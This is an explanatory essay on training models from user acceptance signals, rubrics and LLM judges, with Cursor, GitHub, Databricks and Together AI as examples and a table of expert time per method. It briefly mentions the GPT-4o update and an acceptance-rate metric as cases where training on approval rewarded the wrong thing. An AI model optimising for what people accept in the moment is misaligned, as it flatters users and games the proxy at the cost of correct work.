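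These techniques are now part of commercial products. *Introducing Agent Bricks*, by Meng, Uhlenhuth and colleagues, describes a Databricks service that combines written feedback, TAO, fine-tuning and automatically generated tests. They quote Flo Health as saying that it doubled medical accuracy compared with standard commercial models, but they don't say how Flo measured this or how much its medical experts contributed.

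### Learning from what users accept

Cursor, a coding tool, has published one of the clearest examples of training on usage signals. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Many predictions are wrong, and a wrong one distracts the programmer. The model therefore has to learn when to suggest nothing. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* explains that Cursor designed the reward so that showing a suggestion pays off only if the chance of acceptance is above a target. Suppose the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for silence. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

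0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model does best by staying silent the rest of the time.

This kind of training needs fresh on-policy data. Cursor gets it by releasing a new version of the model to users, recording what they accept, and training on the results. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that each cycle of release and data collection takes one and a half to two hours. A six-week labelling contract, by comparison, delivers one batch a week.

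The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose users had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions before. They would now see 790 and accept about 253, so unwanted suggestions would fall from 750 to 537. The improvement was mostly that the model interrupted people less, which is still useful in a tool that runs at every keystroke.

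However, Cursor measured success with the same signal it trained on, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 had already shown how misleading that can be. A programmer presses Tab because a suggestion looks right at the time, but may delete it a minute later or find a bug in it the following week.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It began to also count how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code, and a later model improved on that measure by 20%. This required no labelling, but it did depend on someone at GitHub noticing that the old measure rewarded the wrong thing.

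Even recording a rejection involves a decision of this kind. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system modelled on Cursor's, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer spends eleven seconds reading a long suggestion and then accepts it, the system still labels it as rejected in the training data.

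Few companies could copy Cursor. The company with 300 employees and five requests each a week produces 75,000 requests a year, and Cursor's Tab feature handles that many in about 16 seconds. Code completion also gives an unusually clear signal, since the user must accept or ignore each suggestion before continuing. A lawyer who closes a chat window after reading an answer about a contract may have found the answer perfect or useless.

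### Rubrics and graders

Companies can now buy reinforcement fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies example requests and a grader, which is anything that can score an answer, and the provider runs the training. Databricks' *Custom Models at Scale* describes a service that records the requests a company's systems already make and trains models on them. In it, Jonathan Frankle, Databricks' chief AI scientist, says success depends far more on good training examples and well-made synthetic data than on the design of the model. People who understand the task still have to choose and check those examples.

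Grading may take little expert time when a program can check the result. An LLM judge can grade other answers using a rubric written for each prompt, an approach Wolfe describes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*.

Writing so many rubrics can take more expert time than making comparisons. If each rubric takes ten hours, as the large laboratories' rubrics easily can, 17 rubrics take about as long as 2,000 five-minute comparisons. A company's rubrics could be much simpler, and one rubric might cover a whole task, such as summarising supply contracts. But the legal experts in JudgmentBench produced poor rankings when they used rubrics, which is a reason to test a rubric before training on it.

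GitHub built a grader for a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. The company had trained earlier versions of the feature by SFT, which could show the model good edits but couldn't teach it what makes an edit bad. SFT also couldn't make full use of GitHub's much larger supply of unlabelled code. The grader solved both problems by scoring the model's own suggestions on that code. Engineers still had to decide what makes an edit good, but only once, when they designed the grader.

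A company can also train a grader on preference pairs. Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) reports that, after DPO on 5,400 pairs, the open model GPT-OSS 120B agreed with human preference labels more often than GPT-5.2 did and was 15 times cheaper to run. The test used RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, so it doesn't show that 5,400 pairs would be enough to reproduce one company's standards. Together AI sells the fine-tuning service used in the study.

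Experts would need 450 hours to label that many pairs from scratch at five minutes each. A judge trained on the pairs can keep scoring answers from later models, which is an advantage over using the pairs to train the policy directly. However, the judge may need fresh labels from time to time, as the reward models in *CharacterFlywheel* did.

### The methods compared

The table compares the expert time for each method, assuming five minutes per label, comment or example and ten hours per rubric. These times are estimates because most of the trials didn't record how long people worked.

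| Method | Expert time | Other data needed | Who ran the test | What people still judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLTHF | 800 hours (9,700 labels) | 161,000 pairs | Researchers at Microsoft and UCLA | Pairs the AI probably got wrong |
| Preference variance | 500 hours (6,000 pairs) | 60,000 prompts, a reward model | Princeton researchers | The selected pairs |
| Budget division | 420 hours or more (5,000 examples) | Extra examples for the small-model tests | Researchers in Singapore and at MIT | Written answers and comparisons |
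| Labelling functions | Not published | 10,000 prompts | Snorkel AI | Which rules to write |
| TAO | None from the customer | Several thousand requests | Databricks | Comparisons behind the reward model |
| ALHF | Under 3 hours (32 comments) | Company documents | Databricks | Faults in the assistant's answers |
| MemAlign | About 4 hours (50 examples) | None | Databricks | Faults in the judge's verdicts |
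| Accepted suggestions | None beyond normal work | 400 million requests a day | Cursor | Each suggestion, while working |
| Rubrics | 10 hours per rubric | Requests, an LLM judge | Yang and colleagues (ranking only) | The criteria and their weights |
| Judge trained on pairs | 450 hours (5,400 pairs) | An open model | Together AI | Pairs used to train the judge |

The methods that need the least new labelling use written comments or other people's labels. For a company whose standards are easy to put into words, a few hours of written corrections are the obvious first thing to try. A company whose experts can recognize a good answer but can't explain why it is good may still need comparisons, though choosing the pairs well should reduce the number required.

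These times don't include checking whether the tuned model is better. A company's experts would need about 33 hours to compare its answers with the old model's on 400 prompts, and the win rate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus five percentage points. To confirm a win rate of 52%, they would need about 2,400 comparisons, more than the 2,000 that the company in the earlier example collected to train its model on each task.
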